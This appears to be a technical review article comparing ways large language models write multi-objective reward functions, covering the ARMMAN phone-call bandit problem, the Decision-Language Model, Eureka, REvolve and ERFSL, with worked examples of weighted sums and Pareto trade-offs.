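# Multi-objective reward design with large language models: prompting compared with external search and selection

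## Reward functions, conflicting objectives and language models that write reward code

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The formula or code that computes the reward is called a reward function. For a long time human experts wrote reward functions. Since about 2023 researchers have also used large language models, which can turn a request in plain English into a few lines of Python.

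Writing a reward function is harder when the requested objectives conflict. For example, a health worker may want an automated system to favour both poorer and older patients when there are too few nurses for both groups. In a prompt-based method, the user describes the trade-off in the prompt, and the language model determines how to balance the objectives. In external selection, the language model writes many candidate reward functions, each is scored on every objective, and one is selected by a stated rule outside the model.

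### The reward design problem

People who write reward functions rarely care about the reward itself. They care about what the trained policy does. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated the two in 2009: the reward is what the learning system maximises, and the fitness is what the designer uses to judge the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward-writing methods, states the resulting problem in one line:

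R* = the R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

In the expression, R is a reward function, A is a training procedure that takes R and returns a policy, and F is the score the designer gives that policy. Training involves chance, so the same R can produce a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next. E averages the score over runs. The reward design problem is to find the R with the highest average score.

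Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cube. The reward function might give a small reward for moving the gripper close to the cube, a larger one for touching it and a still larger one for raising it. F might be the share of attempts in which the arm lifts the cube and holds it, so eight successes in ten give F = 0.8. One could train on F directly, but an untrained arm almost never lifts a cube by accident, so it would get a long run of zeros and learn very little from them. The extra rewards guide the learning, but they also let the arm gain reward without doing what its designer wanted, for example by touching the cube and never lifting it.

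The quality of R is hard to judge from its code, because F applies to the trained policy. Testing each candidate reward therefore requires a training run. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model to write rewards for simulated robots, cites a survey of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said the rewards they ended up with were sub-optimal.

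Methods also differ in whether they can query F. Simulated robot tasks usually come with a measure of success, and Eureka queries it for every candidate. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a public-health problem where F stands for the goal behind a user's sentence, and its search has no access to F. This difference matters a good deal when objectives conflict, because whoever writes F down has already decided how much of one objective to give up for another. If F exists only in the user's head, that decision still has to be made at a later step.

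### Several objectives in one number

A standard training algorithm needs a single number because it must rank courses of action, and a list of numbers does not always give a ranking. If one action is safer and another is faster, the algorithm cannot determine which to reinforce until safety and speed are expressed in a common unit.

Researchers have long disputed whether a single number can express every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the claim that it can, known as the reward hypothesis, to Richard Sutton and others, and notes that anyone who accepts it must treat all goals as comparable and measurable on one scale. David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors argued in 2021 that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a direct reply to them. The strong form of the hypothesis has known counterexamples.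 *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes problems where the goal is to maximize one quantity while keeping another within a limit, and reports a proof that in general no single reward can express them. The methods compared here all train or plan on one number, so they still have to combine the objectives into that number at some point.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, illustrate conflicting objectives with a humanoid robot that has to push a heavy box to a target. The robot must walk while keeping its balance, make contact with the box and push it smoothly. Giving any one of these too much weight disrupts the others, and if the reward is mainly for the box reaching the target, the robot may learn to throw it.

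The usual way to combine objectives is a weighted sum, which multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results. One reward function that Eureka produced for a robot hand turning an object is 0.5 × (closeness to the desired rotation) + 0.3 × (closeness of the fingertips to the object) − 0.2 × (a penalty for spinning too fast). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* observes that most rewards written as Python functions take this form. The weights are easy to misread because a component that ranges from 0 to 100 will dominate one that ranges from 0 to 1 even if both have a weight of 0.5, and because the user can't tell from the weights how much of each objective the trained policy will achieve.

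It therefore helps to compare candidates by their results. Suppose a search has produced four candidate rewards, and someone has trained a policy on each and scored it out of ten for its benefit to poorer patients and to older patients. (The figures are invented.)

| Candidate | Poorer patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 |
| M | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 |

One candidate dominates another when it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. M dominates D, so there is no reason to pick D, however the two groups are weighted. No candidate dominates P, Q or M, so these three form the Pareto front. Choosing among them requires a judgement about who should benefit.

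A weighted sum of the scores makes that judgement, but it cannot express every possible one. If poorer patients have a weight of w and older patients 1 − w, then P scores 10w, Q scores 10(1 − w) and M scores 4. Either P or Q scores at least 5 for any value of w, so no choice of weights selects M, the only candidate on the front that helps both groups. A rule that selects the candidate with the highest worst score would choose M.

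*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls weighted sums by far the most popular way to combine objectives in this kind of problem. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that supports their use. Under standard conditions, the outcomes of all possible policies form a convex set, meaning one without dents, so each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights. Intuitively, this is because policies can be mixed. Following P's policy half the time and Q's the other half would give each group 5 on average, which beats M. But the result concerns the full set of policies, whereas a language-model search produces perhaps twenty reward functions, which may not include the useful mixtures. With so few candidates, the rule for choosing among them can matter as much as the weights.

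### Restless bandits and the ARMMAN phone calls

The main direct comparison between prompting and external selection uses a planning problem called a restless bandit. In the original bandit problem, a player chooses which of several slot machines, or "bandits", to play. In the restless version, a planner looks after N agents and can help at most K of them each round. In the simplest case, each agent is in either a good or a bad state, and help changes its odds of being in the good state next round. The problem is called "restless" because agents also move between states when nobody helps them.

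ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, faces this problem every week. Its mMitra programme sends automated one- to two-minute voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them very poor, with health advice suited to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that roughly 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can make live calls to encourage mothers or sort out practical difficulties, but there are thousands of mothers and a fixed number of calls. In the model, each mother is an agent and each live call is a unit of help. A mother is in the good state, s = 1, if she listened to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds, and otherwise s = 0. The default reward function is R(s) = s, which gives one point per engaged mother per week.

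Finding the best possible plan is computationally intractable at this scale, so planners use a shortcut from the mathematician Peter Whittle that gives each agent (here, a mother) a priority score. This score, the Whittle index, is the smallest subsidy for not calling a mother this week that would make calling and not calling her equally attractive to the planner. The more good a call would do her, the larger the subsidy has to be. Each week the planner computes the index for every mother and calls the K mothers with the highest values.

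A simplified example has two invented mothers, Asha and Meena, and a planner that looks only one week ahead and values next week's reward at 0.9 of this week's. Asha has a 20% chance of being engaged next week without a call and 60% with one, so her index is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.36. A call raises Meena's chance from 70% to 80%, so her index is 0.09 and Asha gets the call. The real index also counts the effects in all later weeks. The index ranks people by how much a call would raise their chance of engaging, rather than by how badly they are doing, so a woman with a 5% chance with or without a call has an index of zero.

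The planner's results in the field have been mixed. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes ARMMAN's first trial, run in 2021 with 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. The group whose calls followed the Whittle index had 32% less cumulative loss of engagement than the group that received no calls. Calling women in order of enrolment reduced the loss by about 5%, which could easily be chance. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) reports that two follow-up studies in 2022 found no significant effect. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues later tested a version whose prediction model they had trained to improve the final calling decisions, and it cut the loss by 31% in a trial with 9,000 women. ARMMAN used the system from April 2022, and it reached more than 350,000 mothers.

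All of those trials concern planning for engagement across the whole population, and none tests a reward function written by a language model. The experiments that do test such functions use simulations built partly on ARMMAN's data.

ARMMAN may need to rewrite the reward when its priorities change, such as when it enters a new region or its staff decide that some group needs more attention than the default gives it. Changing the reward function is a convenient way to reflect new priorities because the index scales with the reward. Doubling the reward for Meena's engagement doubles her index from 0.09 to 0.18, and setting the reward to zero reduces her index to zero.

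### One English sentence, two reward functions

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, call each objective in a user's request a preference clause, and a request with two or more of them a composite prompt. Their worked example is "Prioritize agents with A=0 and prioritize agents with B=1", where A and B are features that each take the value 0 or 1. To make it concrete, let A = 0 mean that a mother has a low income and B = 1 that she is older. They give two reward functions that a language model might reasonably write:

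R′ = s(1 − A)B

R″ = s(1 − A) + sB

R′ multiplies the two conditions and R″ adds them. Each of the four kinds of agent earns the following for a week in the good state. In the bad state, s = 0 and all of them earn nothing.

| Agent | Reward under R′ | Reward under R″ |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and older (A=0, B=1) | 1 | 2 |
| Low income only (A=0, B=0) | 0 | 1 |
| Older only (A=1, B=1) | 0 | 1 |
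| Neither (A=1, B=0) | 0 | 0 |

R′ counts only women who meet both conditions, so it gives a poor young mother no more weight than a prosperous young one, even though the request explicitly named poor mothers. R″ counts women who meet either condition and gives double weight to those who meet both.

The difference between R′ and R″ changes who gets a phone call. Suppose Meena is older and has a low income, while Asha is older but does not have a low income. Under R′, Asha's index falls to zero and Meena's stays at 0.09, so the health worker calls Meena. Under R″, Meena's index doubles to 0.18, but Asha's stays at 0.36, so the health worker calls Asha.

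The English sentence does not settle which of these the user meant. "Poorer mothers and older mothers" can describe the women who are both, or everyone who is either. A reward could also give a single point to every woman who meets at least one condition, with no bonus for meeting both, count age three times as heavily as income, or keep a small reward for everybody else. Behari and colleagues kept such a reward in their own reference function for favouring the oldest mothers, which used 0.1s for every woman and added 2s for those in the oldest group. The user may not have considered any of these choices, in which case there is no correct reading for a more capable language model to find.

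A user also can't predict all of a reward function's effects by reading its code. R″ gives the two conditions the same weight, but if calls work better for older women, the index will send more calls to them, and the low-income clause may have little effect. The user can find this out only by running the policy and looking at who benefits.

### Proposing, scoring and choosing

A method for writing rewards does up to three jobs: proposing one or more candidate rewards, scoring each candidate (usually by training or planning on it and measuring the result), and choosing which to keep. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has separate stages for checking the code and for training policies, but three jobs are enough to show where the trade-off lies.

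A trade-off can enter at any of these steps. A language model that proposes only products like R′ excludes the additive reading before any candidate is measured, because later steps can choose only from the candidates already written. If scoring yields a single number, the formula for that number sets the trade-off. Scoring each objective separately leaves the trade-off open until a candidate is chosen, when either a language model's judgement or an explicit rule must resolve it.

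Systems in which "a language model designs the reward" differ in what the language model does and how the final reward function is chosen. In the simplest, the language model writes one reward function in response to a single query, and the user accepts it. Behari and colleagues' Decision-Language Model simulates the candidate reward functions and has the language model choose one after reading the outcomes. Eureka relies on the success measure that comes with a robot task. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ERFSL, in which the language model writes a component for each requirement and then tunes the weights. In Verma, Boehmer and colleagues' Social Choice Language Model, the language model does not make the final choice. The same is true of Lee and colleagues' RDA, which uses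 a model that can interpret video as well as text.

| Method | Who proposes | Who scores | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single query | Language model, one candidate | Nobody | Nobody; there is only one candidate |
| Decision-Language Model | Language model | A simulator tabulates who benefits, without giving a score | Language model, after reading the tables |
| Eureka | Language model | The task's own success measure, applied to each trained policy | A fixed rule: highest score |
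| ERFSL | Language model, one component per requirement and several sets of weights | Training runs, which a language model summarises in words | Language model picks which weights to revise, until the policy meets the requirements |
| Social Choice Language Model | Language model | A simulator or a language model, one score per preference clause | A rule for combining the scores, which the user selects |
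| RDA | Vision-language model | Vision-language model, which rates videos of the policy on each subtask | A fixed rule: highest average rating |

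## Leaving the trade-off to the prompt

Some prompt-based methods give the language model little more than the user's request, while others also include simulated results for earlier reward functions.

### A language model in place of the reward function

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as the reward. Each prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's aim, a text account of what the learning system had just done, and a question asking whether this behaviour met the aim. A small program turned the answer into 1 or 0, and the training algorithm used that number as the reward.

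The user could convey the aim through examples. In a negotiation game where two players divide books, hats and balls, researchers gave GPT-3 three sample negotiations, each marked yes or no for the desired style, with a short explanation. GPT-3 labelled new negotiations correctly about 90% of the time, averaged over four styles such as "stubborn" and "competitive". A conventional classifier trained on the same three examples was correct 50% of the time. Ten volunteers also chose their own styles and examples. Some wanted a "polite" or "considerate" negotiator, which few people could define in code. The volunteers rated the resulting negotiators 3.72 out of 5 for how well they fit the chosen style, compared with 1.56 for negotiators trained on the opposite labels.

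A test on matrix games comes closer to the problem of conflicting objectives. In these games, two players each choose an action, and each of the four possible outcomes gives both players a payoff. Kwon and colleagues listed the outcomes and asked GPT-3 which of them satisfied a named principle, such as the largest total payoff or the highest minimum payoff. The user therefore supplied the rule for the trade-off in the prompt, and GPT-3 had to apply it. Its answers were free of wrong outcomes 61% of the time, against 19% when the prompt named no principle. GPT-3 could define most of the principles correctly, so many of its errors came from applying them to the numbers. Policies trained on its answers reached 88%, because a policy needs to learn only one correct outcome.

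The GPT-3 version in these tests dates from 2022, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes with a four-row table. The yes-or-no reward is a separate limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. If a policy helps poorer patients a lot and older patients a little, the language model can only accept or reject it, so the training algorithm gets no information about how far the policy was from a better balance.

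### One query, one reward function

A language model can instead write the reward function once, as code. The code then runs without further queries to the model, always returns the same number for the same situation, and can be inspected. For the phone-call problem, the prompt needs the user's request, a numbered list of facts about each mother, and an instruction to return one line of Python.

Leaving the trade-off to the prompt takes the least compute, since it requires no policy training before the choice. But the language model has to set the weights before anyone has seen who benefits. The user also gets no alternatives to compare, and if they dislike the resulting balance, they can only reword the request and try again.

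### How the Decision-Language Model works

Behari and colleagues added simulation and a second kind of query. Each round of their Decision-Language Model has five steps:

1. The language model reads the generation prompt and writes several candidate rewards.
2. A program trains a policy on each candidate and runs it on a simulated group of mothers.
3. For each candidate, the program tabulates who benefited, by age band, income bracket, education level and so on.
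4. The language model reads the request again, along with each candidate's code and table, and returns the number of the most effective candidate. This step is the reflection.
5. The program adds the chosen candidate to the next generation prompt as a good previous attempt, and a new round begins.

The generation prompt opens with the goal, for example to "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution" while still prioritising everyone. It defines a mother's state as 0 or 1 and describes an array of 43 features, including her age band, language, education, income, preferred call time and whether she, her husband or her family owns the phone. The reward must be positive and rise when the state goes from 0 to 1. The prompt also contains one worked example and a request to explain the code.

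The table gives each group's share of all the weeks in which any mother was engaged, with 36 such percentages for each candidate. In a printed sample for the request about the oldest mothers, one candidate rewarded everybody and added a bonus for women over 30. The other gave everybody a much smaller reward and added a bonus for women over 40. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.17% of engaged weeks under the first candidate and 31.65% under the second, and the language model picked the second.

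Shares can mislead, because a group's share also rises when other people's engagement falls. Suppose older women account for 30 of 100 engaged weeks under one policy and 30 of 80 under another. Their share rises from 30% to 37.5%, although their own engagement hasn't changed.

The Decision-Language Model therefore searches and simulates, as external selection does, and differs mainly in how it chooses. In Behari and colleagues' pseudocode, the language model compares only the current round's candidates at each reflection. A strong first-round candidate can influence later ones as an example, but it cannot be chosen in the final round unless the language model writes it again.

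Behari and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the loop. They assume that the ideal reward is a weighted sum of a few features and that each weight comes from a short list, such as 0.1, 1 and 10. Three features with seven possible weights each give 343 combinations, but a search that adjusts one weight at a time needs only about 21 trials. They prove that some transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can carry out this search, but not that any particular language model does. The proof also assumes that the language model never rates an outcome lower when the weights move closer to the ideal. If a user asks to favour two competing groups without ranking them, there is no ideal set of weights until somebody decides how to share the calls.

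### What the original experiments found

Behari and colleagues tested the method on 16 requests with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. Each simulation used 48 mothers drawn from ARMMAN's anonymised data. The search tried four reward functions, two in each of two rounds.

For every request the researchers wrote a reference reward function, which the language model never saw. They scored each trained policy on this reference and rescaled the result as

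normalised score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

Here R is the policy's reward under the reference function. A score of 0 matches random calling, and 1 matches a policy trained on the reference itself. Some of the results were:

| Group to favour | Default policy | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest mothers | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Women who do not own their phone | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
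| Women registered with an NGO who prefer evening calls | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Both the youngest and the oldest | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Average of all 16 requests | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

(The paper's main text gives slightly higher averages of 0.87 and 0.93.) So a single query accounted for most of the improvement over the default policy. Reflection improved the result by a statistically significant amount on 8 of the 16 requests. It worsened the result on two others by a margin that would rarely arise by chance, including on the request to favour both the youngest and the oldest. Asking Gemini Pro to reason step by step did not significantly improve results overall.

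These experiments provide little evidence about conflicting objectives. Six of the requests combine two traits, such as speaking Marathi and being middle-aged, but the reference function rewards only women who have both, so there is one smaller target group and no trade-off between groups. The request for the youngest and oldest comes closest to a conflict. Its reference function gives women in either age band the same reward and sums the rewards, so a policy could score well while sending most of the calls to whichever band responded better.

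The scores are also weak evidence that the language model set the weights by understanding the request. Every request asks for a "slight" preference, yet every reference function gives 0.1 to an ordinary engaged mother and 2.1 to one in the favoured group, a ratio of 21 to 1. The worked example in the printed generation prompt has the same weights, so Gemini Pro could have matched the reference by copying them. For the women who do not own their phone, its final reward functions contained on average 17% of the features in the reference, but the policies still scored 0.97. Behari and colleagues suggest that the language model may find other features that correlate with the right ones. That would explain the score, but a health worker who read the code would not recognise her request in it.

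### Two attempts at better wording

Verma and colleagues later used the Decision-Language Model as a baseline for their Social Choice Language Model. They replaced the learned policy with the Whittle index, which made simulation faster and more stable, and ran five rounds of four candidates each. Their tables give each group's total engagement, which removes the problem with shares. They also wrote two variants with stronger prompts, but neither matched external selection in their experiments.

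The first variant, DLM-PromptEngg, adds guidance to the reflection prompt on how to read the tables. For a request to favour low-income agents, the language model should check that the rewards for low-income features are high, and it can choose which brackets count as low. This was worth trying because, when Kwon and colleagues varied the wording of a prompt in the negotiation game, the quality of the explanations appeared to affect accuracy more than the choice of keyword or examples.

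But the added guidance covers only requests with a single objective. Suppose the user wants to favour both low-income women and older women, and one candidate is best for the first group while another is best for the second. The language model can follow the guidance for each group in turn and arrive at two different winners. The prompt contains no advice on how to choose between them, such as comparing the total gain or protecting the group that gains less.

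The second variant, DLM-ExtendedPrompt, adds objectives to the prompt in words. One version includes an instruction to avoid unintended shifts, meaning drastic changes along features that the request did not mention, and supplies the default policy's table for comparison. Another includes an instruction to maximise total reward as well, and explains that the language model can add up the figures in the table. Neither version specifies how large a shift must be to count as "drastic" or how much benefit to low-income women would justify a given loss elsewhere.

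*VORTEX* (2025), a later method, puts feedback about the trade-off into the prompt and revises it each round. The language model writes an extra reward, which the system adds to the task's own reward, and a solver computes the policy. The system then measures how useful the policy is for the task and how far it violates the user's preferences, and turns the results into written instructions. One sample instruction is to raise the extra reward for patients under 25 and lower it for those over 60, whom the policy often selected without any benefit. Revisions in plain language replace hand-tuned weights, but the method needs a numerical measure of preference violation, which simpler prompting does not. The stated goal is to increase usefulness and reduce violations, without specifying how much of one to trade for the other.

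### Faults in the printed prompts

Several of the sample prompts in Verma and colleagues' appendix contain mistakes. In the generation prompt for synthetic data, each agent has an array of 15 entries, numbered 0 to 14. The example answers use entries 17, 18 and 19 for agents with high values of feature C, but those numbers should be between 10 and 14. Any candidate that copied them would crash.

One example answer has a second fault. Asked to favour agents with low A and high C, it computes the reward as `state * (agent_feats[0] or 3*agent_feats[19])`. Python's `or` returns the first value that is not zero. Even with the numbering corrected, an agent with both traits would get a weight of 1 and an agent with only high C would get a weight of 3, so the reward would favour the agent that fits the request less well.

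The prompt for ARMMAN's data describes an array of 43 entries but lists only 19. Its sample answer to a request for "young mothers" is `state * agent_feats[7]`. In the printed list, entry 7 marks women who completed sixth to ninth grade, and entry 0 is the youngest age band. In Behari and colleagues' earlier list, entry 7 means ages 10 to 20, so the answer may be left over from the older prompt. If the language model produced the answer from the prompt as printed, it wrote a reward for the wrong group.

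The ARMMAN prompt also has only one example of a request with two traits, "older and rich", and the example answer rewards women who are both, as R′ does in the earlier example. But the experiments mostly concern requests to favour two groups, where a user may well want to include women who belong to just one. Both sample candidates for favouring young mothers and mothers with little education favour only those who are in both groups.

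The reflection prompts have different problems. One opens with the goal of favouring agents with low feature A and closes by asking for the best function for people with high education, a feature that does not exist in that dataset. The DLM-PromptEngg sample starts with high education and ends with low education. The choice between its two candidates is also easy, because one of them subtracts all seven education indicators. Each woman has exactly one education level, so everyone gets a reward of −1 whether or not she is engaged, and calling anybody gains the planner nothing. In the DLM-ExtendedPrompt samples, the two candidates express the same condition in different code and have identical tables, so neither choice could be wrong.

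These samples may be illustrations made for the appendix, since they contain two candidates each and the experiments used four per round. We can't tell from them which faults were present in the actual runs. Errors in the generation prompt would also affect external selection, because the Social Choice Language Model generates its candidates in the same way. A contradictory goal in the reflection prompt would mainly harm the Decision-Language Model, which relies on reflection for its final choice.

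Even if the real prompts were free of errors, this was a fairly weak test of what prompting can do. It used one language model from 2023, and the added guidance did not address a conflict between two groups. A stronger test would include worked examples of such conflicts, give every candidate's results relative to the default policy, and state the balance the user wants.

### What better prompts could fix

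Prompting has advantages. In the Decision-Language Model, the choice takes one query per round on top of the simulations. A user can add an objective by writing another sentence, without waiting for someone to design a score for it. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) similarly argues that fixed numerical rewards are poorly suited to changing preferences, competing objectives and feedback in ordinary language, and that language models can be used to translate these into rewards.

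This flexibility matters most when nobody has a formal measure of the goal. In one request, Behari and colleagues asked a language model to infer which women might have technical trouble reaching a phone. A model can guess sensibly, for instance that a woman is harder to reach if her husband owns the phone, but it can also guess badly. In the printed sample, Gemini Pro chose a reward that gave its largest bonuses to women under 31, a smaller one to Gujarati speakers, and only a minor one for a family-owned phone. Behari and colleagues concluded that such ambiguous requests may need further human input.

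Reading the tables is another likely source of error. Verma and colleagues' tables for ARMMAN's data have 19 figures per candidate, or 76 for a round of four, and the groups differ greatly in size. In one table, women aged 21 to 30 have 469.16 units of engagement and women aged 51 to 60 have 11.96. An extra 12 units would double the older group's engagement but add less than 3% to the younger group's. The standard reflection prompt also omits the default policy's figures, so it does not show whether a candidate has helped or harmed a group. More capable models and better tables would probably reduce these errors.

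The choice is also hard to inspect, because the reflection prompts require the language model to answer in a fixed format with only the candidate's number. A user can read the winning code and its table but cannot find out why it won, or whether the model would make the same trade-off next time. Asking for reasons would help somewhat, but a written explanation may not describe what determined the answer.

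None of these improvements supplies a balance between groups that the user never stated. The user could add one to the prompt as a rule, such as choosing the candidate with the largest gain for whichever group gains less. The language model would need each candidate's gain for each group to apply this rule, and a program that has computed those gains can make the choice itself with one more line of code.

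## Searching for reward components and weights

A selection rule can pick a good compromise only if the search has produced one. Most searches repeat a cycle in which the language model writes candidate reward functions, a program trains a policy on each, and the results are added to the next prompt. Methods differ mainly in how much of the results they include in the next prompt, and in whether a language model or a numerical program sets the weights.

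### Eureka's loop

Eureka's prompt contains a short task description and the source code of the simulated environment, minus any existing reward function. The code tells GPT-4 which variables it can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. The prompt also asks for a reward function that returns each component separately as well as the total. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
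2. A program trains a policy on each one that runs and scores it with the task's own success measure.
3. The program picks the candidate with the highest score.
4. The next prompt shows GPT-4 that candidate's code, along with figures for how each component and the success measure changed during training, and asks for an improved version.

Each Eureka search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, so one task could use up to 400 training runs. Unlike the Decision-Language Model's loop, Eureka keeps the best candidate from all rounds and returns it at the end.

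Writing 16 candidate reward functions at once protects the search against broken code. If each had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in only about one of every 65,000 batches. In every environment tested, the first batch contained at least one reward function that ran.

In later rounds, GPT-4 can change a number, rewrite a component's formula or add a new component. In one example for a robot hand, the first draft adds the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the reward increases as the hand moves away from the object. The revision replaces this with a term that is largest when the fingertips touch the object. Feedback helps more than extra samples, since two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than a single batch of 32.

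### Why a success rate gives little guidance

Suppose the humanoid robot from the earlier example fails to push its box to the target in all ten attempts. Its success rate is zero whether it falls over, never reaches the box or throws it. Each of these failures requires a different change to the reward function, and the success rate doesn't show which change is needed.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a feedback message that shows the same problem with real figures. The task is to spin an object in a robot hand until it reaches a target orientation. Six candidates have average success rates between 1% and 3%, which is hardly enough to rank them. The component figures are more informative. In the top candidate, the reward for spinning rises from 2.10 to 5.09 during training, while the reward for orientation stays near 0.58. In another candidate,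 two components stay at about 1.00 throughout, so they give the training algorithm nothing to improve.

Ma and colleagues tested how much these figures help by removing them from the feedback, leaving only the success measure. The average score on Isaac, a set of nine simulated robot tasks, fell by 28.6%, and it fell more for robots with more complex movements.

When objectives compete, component figures can mislead because they measure the terms GPT-4 wrote, which may not match what the user wants. If GPT-4 defines smoothness too leniently, a jerky robot can score well on it. Eureka also selects the best reward function by the success measure alone, so an objective that the measure omits has no direct influence on the choice.

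Ma and colleagues trained a humanoid to run and, in one version of the search, replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments. That humanoid ran a little more slowly than the one from the standard search, but its gait was visibly steadier, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

### Keeping more than one winner

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that Eureka discards useful reward components. A reward function with a mediocre overall score may contain the best collision penalty in the batch, but Eureka will drop that penalty with the rest of the code.

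REvolve keeps its reward functions in 13 sub-populations. To create a candidate, the program picks a sub-population, favouring those with high average scores, and then picks one or two parents from it, favouring the better ones. Half the time GPT-4 mutates a single parent by changing one component. Otherwise it performs crossover, combining the best components of two parents. The program keeps the new candidate if it scores at least the average for its sub-population. Candidates occasionally move between sub-populations, which spreads useful components.

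The scores come from human evaluators, who watch pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips, choose the better clip in each pair, and tick boxes for what went well or needs work. The Elo system, which ranks chess players from their game results, turns these choices into scores, and the ticked boxes go into GPT-4's prompt. This avoids the need for a formal success measure, which may be as hard to write for driving as the reward itself. But an evaluator who prefers a slow, smooth drive to a fast, jerky one is trading speed for smoothness, and the score doesn't show how much speed they would give up.

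A single score still determines which candidates survive. The search discards a reward function that produces exceptionally smooth driving if the car is so slow that its overall score falls below the average. The search also starts with only 16 candidates in 13 sub-populations, so most sub-populations begin with one candidate or none, which leaves few pairs to combine in the early rounds.

Hazra and colleagues ran REvolve for seven generations of 16 candidates on each of three tasks. In the driving task, mutation and crossover together worked better than crossover alone, which worked better than mutation alone. REvolve outscored Eureka on all three tasks. Each generation of driving policies took about 50 hours to train on 16 high-end GPUs, so the researchers used only two random seeds, and some of these differences may be due to luck.

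### One component for each requirement

Eureka and REvolve let the language model change a reward function's code and its weights at the same time. If the next policy is worse, it can be hard to tell which change caused it. ERFSL handles the code and the weights separately.

Xie and colleagues tested it on a simulation of underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. The vehicles must avoid collisions, stay inside a boundary, reach each sensor before its data overflows and use as little energy as possible. The last two objectives conflict because a vehicle that hurries between sensors uses more energy.

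The user first states the requirements, using numbers where possible (e.g. "zero collisions"). The language model then writes one reward component for each requirement, without seeing any sample rewards. If the environment's code lacks a variable that a component needs, the model can invent one and ask the user to supply it.

The reward critic, a separate prompt, then repairs one component at a time. When training results show that a component doesn't meet its requirement, the critic lists possible causes, checks the code against the environment and the requirement, and writes a corrected version. Faults in the first drafts included wrong signs, miscalculated distances to the boundary and rewards that came too rarely to guide learning. In the experiments, each component needed only one correction.

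To test the critic, Xie and colleagues changed the collision penalty into a collision reward. The critic found and fixed the error. They also gave the faulty code to a baseline modelled on Eureka, with feedback on the whole reward function at once. The baseline changed only the weights, even after they told it in a prompt that the code contained errors. Changing the weights can't fix this error, because the function would still reward collisions.

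This is a single planted error, so it doesn't show that feedback on a whole function always misses such faults. The robot-hand example from Eureka contains a very similar repair. But a component with its own requirement is easier to check. If the collision term is supposed to produce zero collisions and the vehicles keep colliding, the fault is probably in that term or its weight.

### Searching for the weights

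Once the components work, ERFSL looks for weights in three steps, each with its own prompt.

The weight initialiser estimates how large each component's values will be and chooses weights that put them on a similar scale, so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger. It writes five groups of weights, a starting group and four variants that each change some of the starting weights.

After the training runs, the log analyser turns long lists of numbers into a short text summary, for example, that the vehicles had no collisions and used little energy but let data overflow too often. Xie and colleagues added this step because language models, especially small ones, handle long numerical logs poorly.

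The weight searcher reads the summaries for all five groups and proposes five new ones. Like REvolve, it uses mutation and crossover, but on weights instead of code. For each mutation, it specifies which group to start from, which weight to change and whether to raise, lower or fine-tune it. In an invented example, the starting weights are 10 for collisions, 1 for service and 5 for energy. One mutation lowers the energy weight to 1, and another raises the service weight to 2. If both reduce overflow, crossover can combine them into a group with weights of 10, 2 and 1. A traditional genetic algorithm would make such changes at random, but the weight searcher uses the summaries to guide their direction. A separate query writes out the new groups, which keeps each prompt short.

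### How quickly ERFSL found acceptable weights

Xie and colleagues counted how many rounds of adjustment the searcher needed to find a group of weights that met the user's requirements, and averaged each count over five searches.

| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without log analyser | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced by the initialiser | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Not balanced | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
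| Energy weight 500 times too large | 5.20 | 6.40 | 8.60 |

The mean of 0.40 and standard deviation of 0.49 imply that three of the five searches needed no adjustment and two needed one round. With GPT-4o mini, the critic and the searcher worked properly, but the initialiser didn't.

The search from the oversized energy weight was fast because GPT-4o took large steps. It first changed the weight by a factor of five, then by larger factors, and took smaller steps once data overflows started to fall. Dividing by five each time would correct a 500-fold error in about four rounds, so the mean of 5.20 rounds is close to what a sensible person might manage. Each round tests five groups of weights, so the search took about 26 training runs on average. A second baseline, which revised five whole reward functions at a time, took small and fairly random steps and tended to raise other weights when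 it should have lowered the energy penalty. Xie and colleagues report that it needed many more rounds but give no figure.

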